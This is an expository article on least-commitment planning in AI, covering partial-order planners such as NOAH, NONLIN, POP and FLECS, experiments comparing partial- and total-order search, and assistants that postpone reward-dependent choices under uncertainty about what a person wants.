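# Least-commitment planning and the postponement of choices that depend on an unknown reward

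## Plans, rewards and what it means to commit

Least commitment is a principle of automated planning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which programs work out a course of action before anyone carries it out. A program that follows the principle leaves each decision open until a constraint or new information forces it. The decision might be the order of two steps, which machine does a job, or when the job starts. A commitment here means a decision that removes options, and the program postpones commitments because an early one may turn out to be wrong and have to be undone.

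A similar-looking idea comes from research on assistants that act for a person without knowing exactly what the person wants. Such an assistant can start on work that would be useful whatever the person plausibly wants, and postpone the work that depends on what they actually want. It postpones because it doesn't know part of the goal, whereas a classical planner knows its goal from the start and postpones choices about how to reach it.

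### Classical planning

In *Introduction to AI Planning*, Aiello and Georgievski (2024) trace the field to about 1966 and the effort to make a wheeled robot act on its own. The robot, Shakey, could move between locations, push objects and use them to block or unblock doors. From 1971, a program called STRIPS chose the robot's actions and their order, and planning researchers still describe problems in a simplified form of its notation.

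A classical planning problem in that notation has four parts: a set of facts that can be true or false, a set of actions, an initial state and a goal. A state is the collection of facts that hold at one moment. Each action *a* has preconditions, which must hold before anyone can perform it, and effects, which consist of a list of facts that it adds and a list that it deletes. Performing *a* in state *s* therefore gives the new state

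*s′* = (*s* ∪ add(*a*)) \ del(*a*).

The goal is a set of facts that must hold at the end. A plan is a sequence of actions after which the goal holds, and each action's preconditions must be met when it is taken.

Aiello and Georgievski illustrate this with a person, a set of keys and a door. The person is inside or outside and has the keys or lacks them, and the door is locked or open, which makes eight states. At the start, the person is inside without the keys and the door is locked. The goal is to be outside with the keys. Unlocking has two preconditions, that the door is locked and that the person has the keys, so the person must get the keys first. The plan "get the keys, unlock the door, leave" works because getting the keys allows the person to unlock the door, and unlocking it allows them to leave.

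Classical planning is simple because it makes strong assumptions. The planner knows the initial state completely, and every action has exactly one outcome. Nothing changes except through the planned actions, so there are no other agents. A plan either reaches the goal or fails, with no degrees of success, and the model does not represent time explicitly. Few real environments satisfy all these assumptions, and much of the later research drops one or another of them.

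Even with every assumption in place, finding a plan can be hard. Aiello and Georgievski give the example of a freight company with 250 trucks, 250 containers and 720 locations. The action "load this container on this truck at this place" then has 250 × 250 × 720 = 45 million versions. In general, deciding whether a plan exists is PSPACE-complete, so it is at least as hard as any problem a computer can solve using memory polynomial in the problem's size.

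Planners deal with this by search. The simplest kind starts from the initial state, picks an action whose preconditions hold, computes the resulting state and repeats. Eventually it picks a wrong action. Suppose the program in the door example may use at most three steps, and after "get the keys" and "unlock the door" it tries "drop the keys". It has now used all three steps, and the person is still inside. The program deletes the last step, returns to the state before it and tries "leave" instead, which reaches the goal. Returning to an earlier choice is called backtracking.

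The program had not yet acted on its plan, so it only had to undo an entry in a data structure, and it lost only the time it had spent on that entry. That time can still be very long. With ten options at each of six steps, there are a million possible sequences, and a poor first choice can lead the program to try a hundred thousand of them before it revisits that choice.

### Acting for a person before the reward is known

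Several of the classical assumptions fail for an assistant in an office or a kitchen. *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (Boutilier, Dean and Hanks, 2011) uses the example of a robot that collects a user's mail, brings coffee and tidies a laboratory. When the robot tries to move to the next room, it might succeed 90% of the time and stay where it is the other 10%. Mail arrives and the laboratory gets messier without the robot doing anything. Describing this office takes only six features, such as the robot's location and whether the user has asked for coffee, but they combine into 400 states.

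The standard model for such problems is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a table of probabilities and a reward function. For each state and action, the table gives the probability of every possible next state. The reward function assigns a number to each state or outcome according to how good it is for the person the agent serves. The name comes from the Markov assumption that the present state contains everything about the past that helps to predict what happens next. Since an action may fail, a fixed sequence of steps is no longer enough. The solution is a policy, a rule that gives an action for every state, and a good policy has a high expected total reward.

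Boutilier and colleagues point out that most planning models in artificial intelligence are special cases of this one. In a classical problem, for example, one outcome of each action has probability 1, the starting state is known, and only reaching the goal earns a reward.

All of this assumes that someone has written down the reward function, but an assistant may have to start without it. The usual way to represent this situation is a set of candidate reward functions, each with a probability, exactly one of which is true. Reward uncertainty is the agent's uncertainty about which candidate is true. It differs from uncertainty about the world. The office robot may have to go to the mail room to find out whether there is mail, and a better sensor would spare it the trip. But a kitchen robot with perfect cameras still can't see which pie its owner would like. It has to learn that from the owner's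 answers or behaviour.

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) models this as a game in which a human and a robot receive the same reward. Only the human observes the parameters that determine the reward, but both players know the initial probability of each possible set of values. Such models are now called assistance games. Because the robot's reward depends on what the human wants, the robot benefits from learning what that is, and designers don't need to add learning as a separate objective.

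The probabilities change as evidence comes in. In an example from *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), a person and a robot take turns building with blocks, and the person has one of two Tetris shapes in mind. After each of the person's moves, the robot updates its probabilities by Bayes' rule, so a shape becomes more probable if someone who wanted it would have been more likely to make that move than someone who wanted the other. The accuracy of this inference depends on the robot's model of how people act on their wishes.

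There can be far more than two candidates. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, developed an assistant that helps a player build a house in the video game Minecraft, where there are more than 10^400 possible houses. They designed the task so that different kinds of help require different amounts of knowledge. Digging a foundation requires very little information about which house the player has in mind, whereas adding the final decorations requires specific information. The assistant can therefore do useful work long before it has identified the goal, provided that it picks work that requires little information about the goal.

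A robot baking a pie follows the same pattern on a smaller scale. Rohin Shah, a research scientist at DeepMind, described this example on the podcast TalkRL, drawing on *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning*, a paper by Shah and colleagues. The robot has to bake the pie for Alice, who is at the office and can't be reached. She might want apple, blueberry or cherry, and a guess would probably be wrong. The crust is the same for all three, so the robot plans to make the crust, wait for Alice to come home, ask which filling she wants and then add it. Shah contrasts this with a design in which one module estimates the reward function and a second module acts on the estimate. That design doesn't allow a plan in which the robot does some of the work before asking and some after.

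A simplified version is enough to compare the two kinds of postponement. A robot makes a pie in three one-hour jobs: dough, filling and baking. The person wants either apple or cherry, and the robot has only a probability for each until the person answers later. The filling is a reward-dependent choice, meaning that its best option differs between the candidate reward functions. The dough is not reward-dependent because it is the same for both pies.

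### Three places to make a commitment

A planner can choose cherry for a pie by writing it into an unfinished plan, by including it as an instruction in a schedule that other people have already received, or by putting cherries in the dough. All three are commitments, but undoing them has different consequences in each case.

While a program is still building a plan, it can undo a bad choice by backtracking, which takes extra computation. It deletes "cherry" and everything it built on that choice, then continues from there. A person waiting for the plan may notice only a delay.

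Once people have acted on a schedule, changing it can be a bad idea even if the new schedule is better on paper. Geiger (2010), in *On the comparison of plans*, looks at factories, where planners have to revise schedules already in use because machines break down, operators fail to turn up and rush orders come in. By then people have ordered material, arranged for tools and told customers when to expect delivery. Geiger describes a trade-off between utility, the quality of the new schedule, and stability, its closeness to the old one.

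Earlier measures of this disruption mostly added up how far the starting times had moved. Some counted only the operations that now start earlier, on the grounds that an early start catches people unprepared, while a delay already counts against the schedule in other ways. Geiger's objection is that none of them considers when the change takes effect. Moving tomorrow's job leaves suppliers no time to adapt, and moving a job next month leaves them plenty. The proposed measure multiplies the shift in each operation's starting time by a weight that shrinks with distance from the present:

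instability = Σ *I*^(min(*s*, *s′*) − *t*₀) · |*s′* − *s*|

Here *s* and *s′* are the old and new starting times of an operation, *t*₀ is the moment of rescheduling, and *I* is a number between 0 and 1, found by asking the planner how quickly the impact fades. If it fades by 20% over a working week of five days, *I* is about 0.956. A two-day slip then adds 2 to the total for a job due to start now, but only about 1.3 for a job two working weeks away. Geiger had not yet tried the measure on real scheduling problems, and the weights depend on a manager's judgement, but it is easy to accept that a commitment in a schedule becomes firmer as its date approaches.

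*A Variational Quantum Algorithm for Multi-Skill Project Scheduling* (2026) addresses the same concern with an optional penalty for every work assignment that differs from the previous calendar, because workers expect predictable plans. The penalty has to be small enough that the program can still make the changes new information requires. The paper's experiments leave the penalty out, so its effect in practice is unknown.

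Once an action has taken place in the world, undoing it requires more action, if it is possible at all. Canonaco, Pozanco and Borrajo (2026), in *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions*, measure the cost of undoing an action. In their example, an agent shops online for a user, and every action costs 1 unit except returning an item, which costs 10. Adding an item to the cart can be undone in a single step of cost 1, whatever the outcome. Undoing an order costs more, and the amount depends on whether the parcel has left. If it hasn't, the agent can cancel, search for the item again and put it back in the cart, for a total of 3. If it has, the cheapest way to restore the earlier situation costs 12.

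Even 12 is optimistic, because the item may become unavailable whenever the agent tries to put it back in the cart. The agent then has to search and try again, with no limit on the number of attempts. Canonaco and colleagues therefore distinguish the effort needed for a recovery that might work from the effort needed for one that is certain to work. They let the agent proceed alone only when a certain recovery takes little effort, and suggest that it may need a human's approval before taking other actions.

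Some actions cannot be undone. No sequence of kitchen actions turns a baked cherry pie back into dough and cherries. Before baking, the robot can still set aside the cherry filling and make apple instead, though this wastes fruit and time.

Classical planning research had few opportunities to study such cases. *On Reasonable and Forced Goal Orderings* (2011) finds that most of the problems researchers commonly used to test their planners are invertible, meaning that further actions can undo whatever an action does. The door example is also invertible, since anyone who picks up the keys can drop them again. Experiments on these test problems can show how much search an early commitment wastes, but they are poor evidence about the damage from acting too soon, because in most of the problems no action does lasting damage.

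Suppose the person has already asked for apple. A planner can leave open whether to make the dough or the filling first, since either order works, and settle it only if something else forces a choice, such as having a single mixing bowl. Everything relevant is in the problem description, and a wrong choice requires some backtracking. If the person has not yet answered, the robot leaves open which filling to use. More computation won't reveal the answer, the person has no pie while the robot waits, and a mistake can't be undone after baking. Is postponing the choice of filling the same principle as postponing a decision in a planner?

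## How a partial-order planner leaves decisions open

Planning researchers have long used a three-block puzzle to explain which decisions a planner leaves open and what makes it settle them. Knowing this helps in comparing the two kinds of postponement.

### The Sussman anomaly

Block C sits on block A, and A and B stand on a table. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. A robot may move only one block at a time, and the block must have nothing on top of it.

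Chapman (1985), in *Planning for Conjunctive Goals*, points out that finishing either half of the goal first blocks the other. If the robot starts by putting B on C, A is stuck at the bottom of the pile. If it takes C off and puts A on B, it can't move B because A is on top. The shortest solution is to move C to the table, B onto C and A onto B. The first move uncovers A so that it can go onto B, but the robot puts B on C before finishing that half. A planner that must finish one half before starting the other can't produce this plan.

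Researchers call the puzzle the Sussman anomaly, after Gerald Sussman, who wrote an early planner called HACKER. HACKER relied on what Sussman called the linear assumption that subgoals are independent, so a program can achieve them in any order and repair whatever goes wrong. Cohen (1982), in *Planning and Problem Solving*, traces HACKER's attempt at the three blocks. The program takes C off A and puts A on B. To put B on C it would have to take A off again, so it starts over with the two goals in the opposite order. This time it puts B on C, which leaves A underneath both. After trying both orders, HACKER ends up with a plan that has unnecessary moves.

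A later program, INTERPLAN, did find the three-move plan. It moved the subgoal of clearing A to the front and started a third time. Two goals have only two possible orders, but ten have more than 3.6 million, and a program that keeps restarting may solve the same subgoal repeatedly.

### Recording only the orderings that matter

In *The Nonlinear Nature of Plans*, Sacerdoti (1975) proposed that a plan doesn't have to be a sequence while a program is still working on it. People think of plans as sequences because they usually carry out one step at a time. Sacerdoti's planner, NOAH, avoided "premature commitments" to an order by storing a partial ordering, which fixes the order of some pairs of actions and leaves other pairs unordered. In 1976, the vision researcher David Marr stated a "principle of least commitment" for visual processing.

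Cohen shows how NOAH handles the three blocks. It begins with the two halves of the goal in no order and expands each into smaller steps. One half becomes "clear A, clear B, put A on B", and the other becomes "clear B, clear C, put B on C". Routines called critics then look for conflicts. One critic finds that putting A on B would cover B, which must be clear before it can go onto C, so it places "put A on B" after "put B on C". Another removes the duplicate "clear B". NOAH reaches the three-move plan without backtracking because it never chose an order it later had to undo.

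According to Georgievski and Aiello's *An Overview of Hierarchical Task Network Planning* (2014), NOAH was also the first planner to break broad tasks into smaller ones in this way. Its makers used it to guide human apprentices through assembly jobs. It could give a trained engineer a one-line instruction and a novice the details.

Two conflicting actions can often go in either order, but NOAH always picked one order and kept no record of the other. Tate (1977) found in *Generating Project Networks* that NOAH therefore could not solve some simple block problems. Tate's own planner, NONLIN, considered both orders and kept the untried one in case the first failed.

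NONLIN also recorded why each step was in the plan. In a house-building project, for example, it might record that step 4 puts up the scaffolding and that step 6 needs it. The scaffolding must then stay up from step 4 to step 6, after which the planner no longer needs to protect it. NOAH couldn't tell the effects that a later step relied on from side effects, so it protected some effects unnecessarily and could miss workable plans. In later planners, records like NONLIN's are called causal links.

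Tate wanted NONLIN to produce project networks, the charts of jobs and precedences that managers use to calculate schedules. Unnecessary orderings leave less freedom in scheduling. NONLIN therefore put one action before another only if the first achieved a condition that the second needed, or if one of them would otherwise undo a condition while another action still depended on it.

SNLP (1991) and UCPOP (1992) expressed these ideas as short algorithms. Much of the planning research of the early 1990s went into making these two planners practical. Both follow the same pattern as POP, a simpler algorithm that fits in six lines.

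### The POP algorithm

POP represents a plan as a triple ⟨*S*, *O*, *L*⟩. *S* is a set of actions, and *O* is a set of ordering constraints such as *a* < *b*, which means that *a* comes before *b*. *L* is a set of causal links. The link

*p* —*q*→ *c*

records that action *p* supplies condition *q*, which action *c* needs.

The algorithm begins with a "null plan" that contains two dummy actions. The start action has no preconditions, and its effects are the facts of the initial state. The end action has no effects, and its preconditions are the goal. The null plan has one ordering, start < end, and no causal links. This lets the algorithm handle the initial state and the goal in the same way as the effects and preconditions of any other action.

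POP also keeps an agenda, a list of the conditions that still have no supplier. It then runs as follows:

1. If the agenda is empty, return the plan.
2. Pick a condition *q* from the agenda, along with the action *c* that needs it.
3. Choose an action *p* that makes *q* true. This may be an action already in the plan, as long as it can still come before *c*, or a new one. Add the link *p* —*q*→ *c* and the ordering *p* < *c*. Place any new action between start and end. If no suitable action exists, fail.
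4. Take *q* off the agenda. If *p* is new, put its preconditions on the agenda.
5. Find every threat to a causal link and add an ordering that removes it. If no consistent ordering does so, fail.
6. Return to line 1 with the enlarged plan.

When the algorithm fails, it backtracks.

An action *t* threatens the link *p* —*q*→ *c* if *t* deletes *q* and the orderings so far still allow *p* < *t* < *c*. Suppose a traveller buys plane tickets, needs them to board, and must put everything down to open a taxi door on the way to the airport. Putting the tickets down deletes "has the tickets" and could happen after the purchase and before boarding, so it threatens the link between them.

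Line 5 can remove a threat in two ways. Demotion puts the threatening action before the supplier (*t* < *p*), so the traveller takes the taxi first and buys the tickets at the airport. Promotion puts the threatening action after the action that needs the condition (*c* < *t*). Here the traveller would have to board the plane before taking the taxi to the airport, so only demotion is possible.

A real traveller would pick the tickets up again. POP can find that plan too, but it has to go back to line 3 and choose "pick up the tickets" as the supplier for boarding, because a causal link specifies a particular supplier and reordering other actions never changes it.

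Lines 2 and 3 are worded differently because POP may have to backtrack over its choice in line 3 but not in line 2. The order in which POP picks conditions from the agenda in line 2 can greatly affect how long it searches, but it never needs to backtrack over that order because it has to deal with all of the conditions eventually. In line 3, choosing the wrong supplier can make the problem unsolvable from there on. POP may also have to backtrack over line 5 whenever promotion and demotion are both possible.

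### Solving the three-block problem

In the puzzle, the start action supplies five facts: C is on A, A and B are on the table, and B and C are clear. The agenda contains the two halves of the goal. To move one block onto another, the robot needs both blocks to be clear and the first to be where the plan expects it. The move covers the second block, so that block is no longer clear.

Suppose that POP picks "B is on C" first. It adds the action "move B from the table to C" and puts three new conditions on the agenda: B is clear, C is clear, and B is on the table. Next it picks "B is clear". That was true at the beginning, so POP adds the causal link

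start —B is clear→ move B.

POP then turns to "A is on B" and adds "move A from the table to B". This move would cover B. Nothing yet determines which of the two moves comes first, so moving A could fall between the start and the moment when B has to be clear. It therefore threatens the link. Demotion would place the move before the start action, which contradicts the rule that every action comes after the start. Promotion is the only possibility left, and POP adds

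move B < move A.

It has now found an ordering that HACKER got wrong, and it hasn't yet considered how to get C off A.

"A is clear" is one of the five conditions remaining on the agenda. The start action can't supply it because C is on A, so POP adds "move C from A to the table" and orders it before the move of A. C has to be clear both to move and to receive B. It is clear at the beginning, so the start action supplies both conditions.

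This creates another threat. Moving B onto C would cover C, and the plan still allows that to happen before C has moved. Demotion again runs into the start action, so POP uses promotion and adds

move C < move B.

The three moves now have a complete order: C to the table, B onto C, A onto B. The start action supplies the four remaining conditions and no action threatens a causal link, so POP returns the plan. The orderings come from the two reasons that Tate allowed. Promotion added two of them to resolve conflicts, and the ordering of C before A comes from a causal link, since moving C clears A.

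### Orders that nothing ever settles

The puzzle might suggest that a partial-order planner always ends up with a sequence. For many everyday problems it doesn't. A traveller going to France has to buy a plane ticket and a guidebook before flying. The plan needs only two orderings:

*O* = {buy ticket < fly, buy guidebook < fly}.

Neither purchase supplies anything the other needs or undoes anything the other provides, so POP leaves the two unordered in the finished plan. The traveller can choose the order on the day, perhaps by which shop is closer. With ten errands of this kind, a single partial-order plan allows 3,628,800 sequences.

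POP guarantees that every total order consistent with the final set *O* achieves the goal. In any such sequence, each precondition of an action has a supplier earlier in the sequence. Because line 5 removed all the threats, every action that could delete the condition comes either before the supplier or after the action that needs it, so the condition is still true when that action is executed. The same reasoning applies to the end action, whose preconditions are the goal.

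The guarantee applies only when each action finishes before the next begins. Two unordered actions may still conflict if they run at the same time. For example, two cooks who start a pie's dough and filling at once may both need the same mixing bowl. Planners that deal with times and shared resources need further constraints.

Chapman had reached a similar guarantee in a different way, starting from an attempt to copy NOAH exactly for use in a larger system. After reading Sacerdoti's account four times and getting the program wrong three times, Chapman had "a planner that worked, but no idea why". Chapman then simplified it into TWEAK and proved that TWEAK is correct and complete, meaning that the plans it returns work and that it finds a plan whenever one exists.

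TWEAK treats an unfinished plan as a description of all the complete plans it could still become, which Chapman calls its completions. A fact is "necessarily" true at some point in the plan if it is true there in every completion, and "possibly" true if it is true there in at least one. Planning ends when every completion solves the problem. The number of completions grows exponentially with the size of the plan, so checking them one at a time would be impractical. Chapman's main technical contribution was a test that determines in polynomial time whether a fact is necessarily or possibly true.

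That speed depends on a very simple description of actions, and Chapman acknowledged that most real domains don't fit it. With richer actions, such as those whose effects vary with the situation, determining what is necessarily true becomes intractable. UCPOP can handle such actions because it adds enough constraints to make a condition hold and then protects that condition with a causal link, so it doesn't have to work out every fact that holds in all completions of the plan.

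### Leaving the choice of object open

In solving the puzzle, POP committed early to where B would come from. To get B onto C, it added "move B *from the table* to C", although the condition only requires that B be on C. This hardly matters with three blocks, but with ten there are 900 different moves, and nine of them put B on C, one for each place B might have been. A planner that has to specify the whole move at once would consider all nine.

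POP can instead add "move B from ?x to C", where ?x is a variable, a placeholder for an object the planner hasn't chosen yet. The plan then needs a fourth component, a set of constraints that each require two variables or objects to be the same or different. The value of ?x remains open until POP looks for a supplier for "B is on ?x". If it chooses the start action, ?x must be the table, because B starts there.

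Variables also change what counts as a threat. Suppose the plan needs B to be clear, and another move puts a block on ?y. That move is a threat only if ?y turns out to be B. POP can wait to add an ordering until the constraints force ?y to be B. Before returning the plan, it checks that every variable has a definite value, so it can't overlook such a threat.

In *Planning with Constraints*, Stefik (1981) had already applied the same idea to laboratory work. Stefik's program, MOLGEN, planned experiments in molecular genetics, including one that makes bacteria produce rat insulin. That experiment needs a bacterium and a vector, a DNA molecule that carries a gene into the bacterium, but the goal doesn't specify which ones to use. When MOLGEN decides to insert the vector into the bacterium, the step works only if the two are biologically compatible. MOLGEN adds compatibility as a constraint and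 leaves both choices open, although it could choose a compatible pair immediately.

Stefik distinguishes a selection, which describes an object fully, from a constraint, which describes it in part. Constraints let his planner, MOLGEN, continue planning before it has chosen any object, because it can derive new constraints from old ones. For instance, MOLGEN plans to use an antibiotic to kill bacteria that do not absorb the vector. The bacteria that absorb it must survive. Since the vector is the only difference between the two groups, MOLGEN derives the constraint that the vector must carry a gene for resistance, before choosing a specific antibiotic, bacterium or vector.

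Cohen reports that planning this experiment produced about a dozen constraints. By the end, the only choices that satisfied all of them were the bacterium *E. coli*, two antibiotics and four vectors, which gave MOLGEN four solutions. Stefik warned against treating the program as a practical aid for geneticists, because its knowledge was too narrow and it failed on some experiments even within its speciality. The insulin case shows that the method can work on a realistic problem, but it is weak evidence of how often the method succeeds.

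How someone describes an action can also force an early choice. A block covers any block it is placed on, but the table always has room. A simple planner therefore needs one action for moving a block onto another block and a second for moving it onto the table. Even if the goal is only to get C off A, the planner must choose between them. UCPOP needs just one action, "move C from A to ?y", with an effect that applies only if ?y is not the table, so it can leave the destination open.

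Effects that apply only in some situations give UCPOP another way to remove a threat, called confrontation. Suppose a dictionary must stay at home and the plan includes taking a briefcase to the office. Moving the briefcase moves everything inside it, so the move threatens the dictionary's location only if the dictionary is in the briefcase. Besides promotion and demotion, UCPOP can add "the dictionary is not in the briefcase" to the agenda, which may lead it to add a step that takes the dictionary out.

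A planner could use a variable for the pie filling too. If its goal is just "a pie", it can plan the dough and the baking with the filling as ?f. But it has to give ?f a value before it returns the plan, and it can pick any fruit in the kitchen, because apple and cherry satisfy the goal equally well. A robot that left the choice open because it didn't know which of the two its owner wants could therefore still end up with the wrong one.

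### What counts as forced

Hendler, Tate and Drummond (1990), in *AI Planning*, use "least commitment" for every kind of choice a planner makes, and mention that other researchers use it only for the order of steps. In either usage, "forced" covers two distinct situations.

In the three-block puzzle, POP had to remove a threat and demotion was impossible, so it used promotion, the only option the constraints left. It would have made the same choice later if it had postponed the decision.

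Now suppose a cook has to set the oven to 180 degrees for a pie and to 220 degrees for bread. The plan contains a causal link from "set the oven to 180" to "bake the pie", and setting the oven to 220 threatens it. The cook can bake the bread before or after the pie, so demotion and promotion are both possible. The planner can't return a plan that leaves the order open, because the cook might then turn up the oven just before the pie goes in. The constraints require the planner to choose an order but don't determine which one, so it picks one and keeps the other for backtracking.

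A planner that faces several flaws, meaning unmet conditions or threats, can first repair those that have only one possible repair. Gerevini and Schubert (1996) built a strategy around such "zero commitment" steps. These steps remove no option that could have led to a solution, and the constraints they add may rule out some of the alternatives for other flaws. In the kitchen, for example, the planner may later add a condition that the bread must be ready before the pie goes in, which settles the order of the two oven settings. POP as described above removes every threat as soon as it appears, even if it has to guess, instead of waiting for such a constraint.

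When MOLGEN has too few constraints to make a decision, it suspends the decision, works on something else, and returns when new constraints have arrived. As Cohen explains, if there is nothing else to work on, MOLGEN switches from its least-commitment cycle to a heuristic one and guesses. It then commits to a choice that no constraint has forced, and has to undo that choice if it leads to a conflict.

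These guesses matter because least commitment reduces backtracking but does not eliminate it. Tate expected NONLIN's first attempt to succeed in most cases, since the program avoided many of the arbitrary choices that earlier planners had made. When the first attempt failed, the search could become very long, because the program might have based many later ordering decisions on one bad early choice.

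### Choosing which action supplies a condition

Ordinary partial-order planners leave open the order of actions and often the choice of objects, but they don't postpone the choice of supplier, the action that will fulfil a condition. *Basic POCL Planning Algorithm*, which describes planners that use causal links, calls a link "a commitment by the planner", meaning that the planner has chosen the supplier. POP makes that commitment in line 3, every time it takes a condition off the agenda.

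A poor choice there can ruin the plan. In the puzzle, POP cleared A by moving C to the table, but it could also have tried moving C onto B. B has to be clear when it moves onto C, so POP would have had to place C's move after B's. By then B is on top of C, and it has to stay there because a causal link protects "B is on C" until the end. C can't move with B on top of it, so no ordering works, and POP has to go back and choose a different way to clear A.

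The usual approach is to create a separate partial plan for each possible supplier of a condition and search among them. This can duplicate a lot of work. If a traveller can reach the airport by taxi, bus or train, the planner makes three copies of the plan. It may then work out the same hotel booking in each copy, although the booking doesn't depend on how the traveller gets to the airport. If five more conditions each have three possible suppliers, there can be 729 copies.

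FABIAN, a planner from 1996, was also designed to postpone this decision. It separates deciding to add a step from deciding which step to add. When a condition needs a supplier, FABIAN adds an abstract action that stands for all the possible ones, such as "travel to the airport", and replaces it with a particular action later. In the meantime, it can plan the hotel booking once. If all the ways of travelling have something in common, such as costing money, it can plan for that once as well.

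FABIAN's designers showed that this can exponentially reduce the number of partial plans the planner explores. They also argued that even in the worst case, it explores only slightly more than a conventional planner such as SNLP. But exploring fewer plans makes a planner faster only if it doesn't spend too much longer on each one.

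## When postponing decisions makes planning faster or slower

Whether a planner finds a plan sooner by leaving the order of actions open depends on the problem and on how the planner searches. Several planning researchers found this when they tested it in the 1990s. For many years before that, researchers had assumed that leaving the order open was faster.

### The argument from search cost

A rough formula for the time a planner needs is

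time ≈ *c* · *b*^*n*

Here *n* is the number of choices the planner must get right before it has a plan, *b* is the average number of options it considers at each choice, and *c* is the time it spends on each partial plan.

The argument for least commitment rests on a comparison between POP and a regression planner, which also works backward from the goal but keeps its plan as a sequence. A regression planner puts each new action before the ones it has already chosen, so picking a goal to work on also fixes when the action for that goal will happen. The wrong pick can ruin the plan, so the planner must be prepared to try every open goal at every step. POP decides the action's position separately, so it never has to backtrack over which open goal it handles first. This makes its *b* smaller by a factor of about the average number of open goals.

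Suppose that five goals are open at every step and three actions could achieve each of them. The regression planner has 15 options at each step and POP has three. Over six steps, that makes about 11.4 million combinations for the regression planner and 729 for POP.

This comparison understates the number of choices POP makes, because POP chooses a supplier for every condition, while the regression planner chooses once per action. POP's *n* can be larger by a factor of up to the maximum number of preconditions per action, which is three in the block puzzle. With twelve choices instead of six, POP has about 531,000 combinations to search, still far fewer than the regression planner. With eighteen, it has 387 million, which is more than the regression planner. POP is usually faster in practice, but the formula doesn't guarantee it.

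POP also has a higher *c*. A plan with *a* actions can have on the order of *a*² causal links, and POP has to check whether each new action threatens any of them and whether the plan's orderings contradict one another. These costs grow polynomially with the length of the plan, whereas *b*^*n* grows exponentially, so a smaller *b* can easily make up for them on large problems.

Leaving actions unordered also makes planning harder in a way the formula doesn't include. A planner that builds a sequence from the initial state onward can calculate exactly what is true after each step. If some actions are unordered, a fact may be true in one order and false in another, so the planner has no single current state to use when deciding what to do next.

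### Two planners that differ only in ordering

POP and a regression planner differ in several ways, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of ordering. In *Total-Order and Partial-Order Planning*, Minton, Bresina and Drummond therefore designed two planners that differ only in how they order a new action. TO, the total-order planner, inserts the action at a definite position in a sequence. UA, the partial-order planner, orders it only relative to the actions it interacts with. Two unordered actions interact if one adds or deletes a precondition of the other, or adds something the other deletes.

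Each partial plan in UA's search corresponds to one or more sequences in TO's search, and no two partial plans share a sequence. So UA's search space is never larger than TO's and can be exponentially smaller. For example, five unordered actions form one partial plan in UA's search but 120 sequences in TO's.

Minton and colleagues ran both planners on 44 random block-stacking problems, 25 times each because the planners made some choices at random. They first used depth-first search, which follows one line of choices to its end before backing up. UA explored fewer plans than TO and took less time, even though it spent slightly longer on each plan.

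The smaller search space doesn't fully explain this result. If solutions were equally common and evenly spread in both spaces, both planners would look at about the same number of plans before finding one. Minton and colleagues suspected that solutions cluster because one bad early choice can leave a large region with no solutions. Depth-first search has to exhaust that region before leaving it, and the region is larger for TO.

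To test this, they switched to iterative sampling, which makes random choices until it reaches a plan or a dead end and then starts again from the beginning. It doesn't stay in a bad region, so the size of the region should matter much less. Both planners did worse than with depth-first search, but UA's advantage disappeared, and the two explored about the same number of plans. This suggests that postponing the order helps mainly by reducing the search needed to recover from bad choices.

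Sacerdoti's reason for postponing the order was different. He argued that a planner can order two actions more intelligently once it knows more about the plan. Minton and colleagues tested this with a rule that prefers whichever ordering leaves the fewest unmet conditions. With depth-first search on problems with six-step solutions, the rule improved UA by 88% and TO by 87%, although UA should have benefited more because TO often fixes an order before the rule has the information it needs. TO with the rule outperformed UA without it. Combining the rule with iterative sampling made both planners much faster still, and they again performed about equally.

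These experiments tested one rule on one kind of problem, and Minton and colleagues constructed a small example in which UA does make better use of the rule. Still, researchers had adopted partial-order planning because of problems like block stacking, and on those problems a simple rule about what to try first mattered more than leaving the order open.

Postponing even more than UA does can make the search larger. UA orders interacting actions immediately, while MT, a third planner modelled on Chapman's TWEAK, leaves some of them unordered until a condition requires an order. Different partial plans in MT can allow the same sequence of actions, so it may examine that sequence several times. Three actions have six possible sequences but 19 possible partial orders, and four actions have 24 sequences but 219 partial orders. Minton and colleagues give an example in which MT explores many more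 plans than TO, although it explores fewer on some other problems.

### Problems that favour early or late ordering

Barrett and Weld looked for the kinds of problems on which partial-order planning has an advantage. According to Minton and colleagues, Barrett and Weld classified problems by what happens when a planner solves the subgoals one at a time. Subgoals are trivially serializable if the planner can solve them in any order without undoing one it has already solved. They are laboriously serializable if some order works but at least 1 in *n* of the orders can force the planner to undo a solved subgoal.

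The same subgoals can be trivially serializable for one planner and laboriously serializable for another. In one of Barrett and Weld's artificial domains, each of 15 actions achieves the goal with the same number. Each action also destroys the precondition of the action numbered just before it, so a plan that uses both must put the lower-numbered one first. A partial-order planner can start with any goal because it can still place the other actions before or after. A planner that has already fixed the positions of its actions may have to undo those choices. The partial-order planner performed significantly better on these problems.

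The tutorial *Subgoal Interactions and Planner Selection* recommends the planner that commits most, rather than least, among those for which most of the problems remain trivially serializable. With greater commitment, each partial plan takes less computation to process, so there is no reason to commit less once the subgoals have stopped interfering.

Veloso and Stone, in *FLECS*, developed a planner that can commit early or late and can switch between the two while working on a single problem. FLECS keeps a simulated current state. At each step, it can do one of two things:

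- It can choose an action for an unmet condition without yet deciding when the action happens. Veloso and Stone call this subgoaling.
- It can take an action whose preconditions already hold, make it the next action in the sequence and update the simulated state. They call this applying.

Subgoaling whenever possible postpones the choice of step order. Applying operators whenever possible commits the planner to an order early, but gives it an up-to-date state for its next decision. If the order turns out to be wrong, the FLECS planner can restore the earlier state and try again.

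Veloso and Stone describe three painting jobs to show when each approach works. In one, a painter has a single brush that never comes completely clean. Light colours must come before dark ones, because any darker paint left in the brush would show. A planner that commits early may put the black parts first and then be unable to use any other colour. One that postpones the order can choose all the painting actions and then sort them from light to dark. They tested an abstract version with 150 random problems of 1 to 15 goals. Planning time grew roughly linearly with the number of goals when FLECS postponed the order, and exponentially when it committed early.

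In another job, the painter has several brushes but can use each only once. If FLECS postpones ordering the painting actions, its simulated state doesn't change, so brush 1 still looks unused after FLECS has assigned it to a part. FLECS then assigns it to the next part as well and has to backtrack later. Applying the first painting action immediately was faster on this job, because the state then showed that brush 1 was used up and FLECS picked brush 2.

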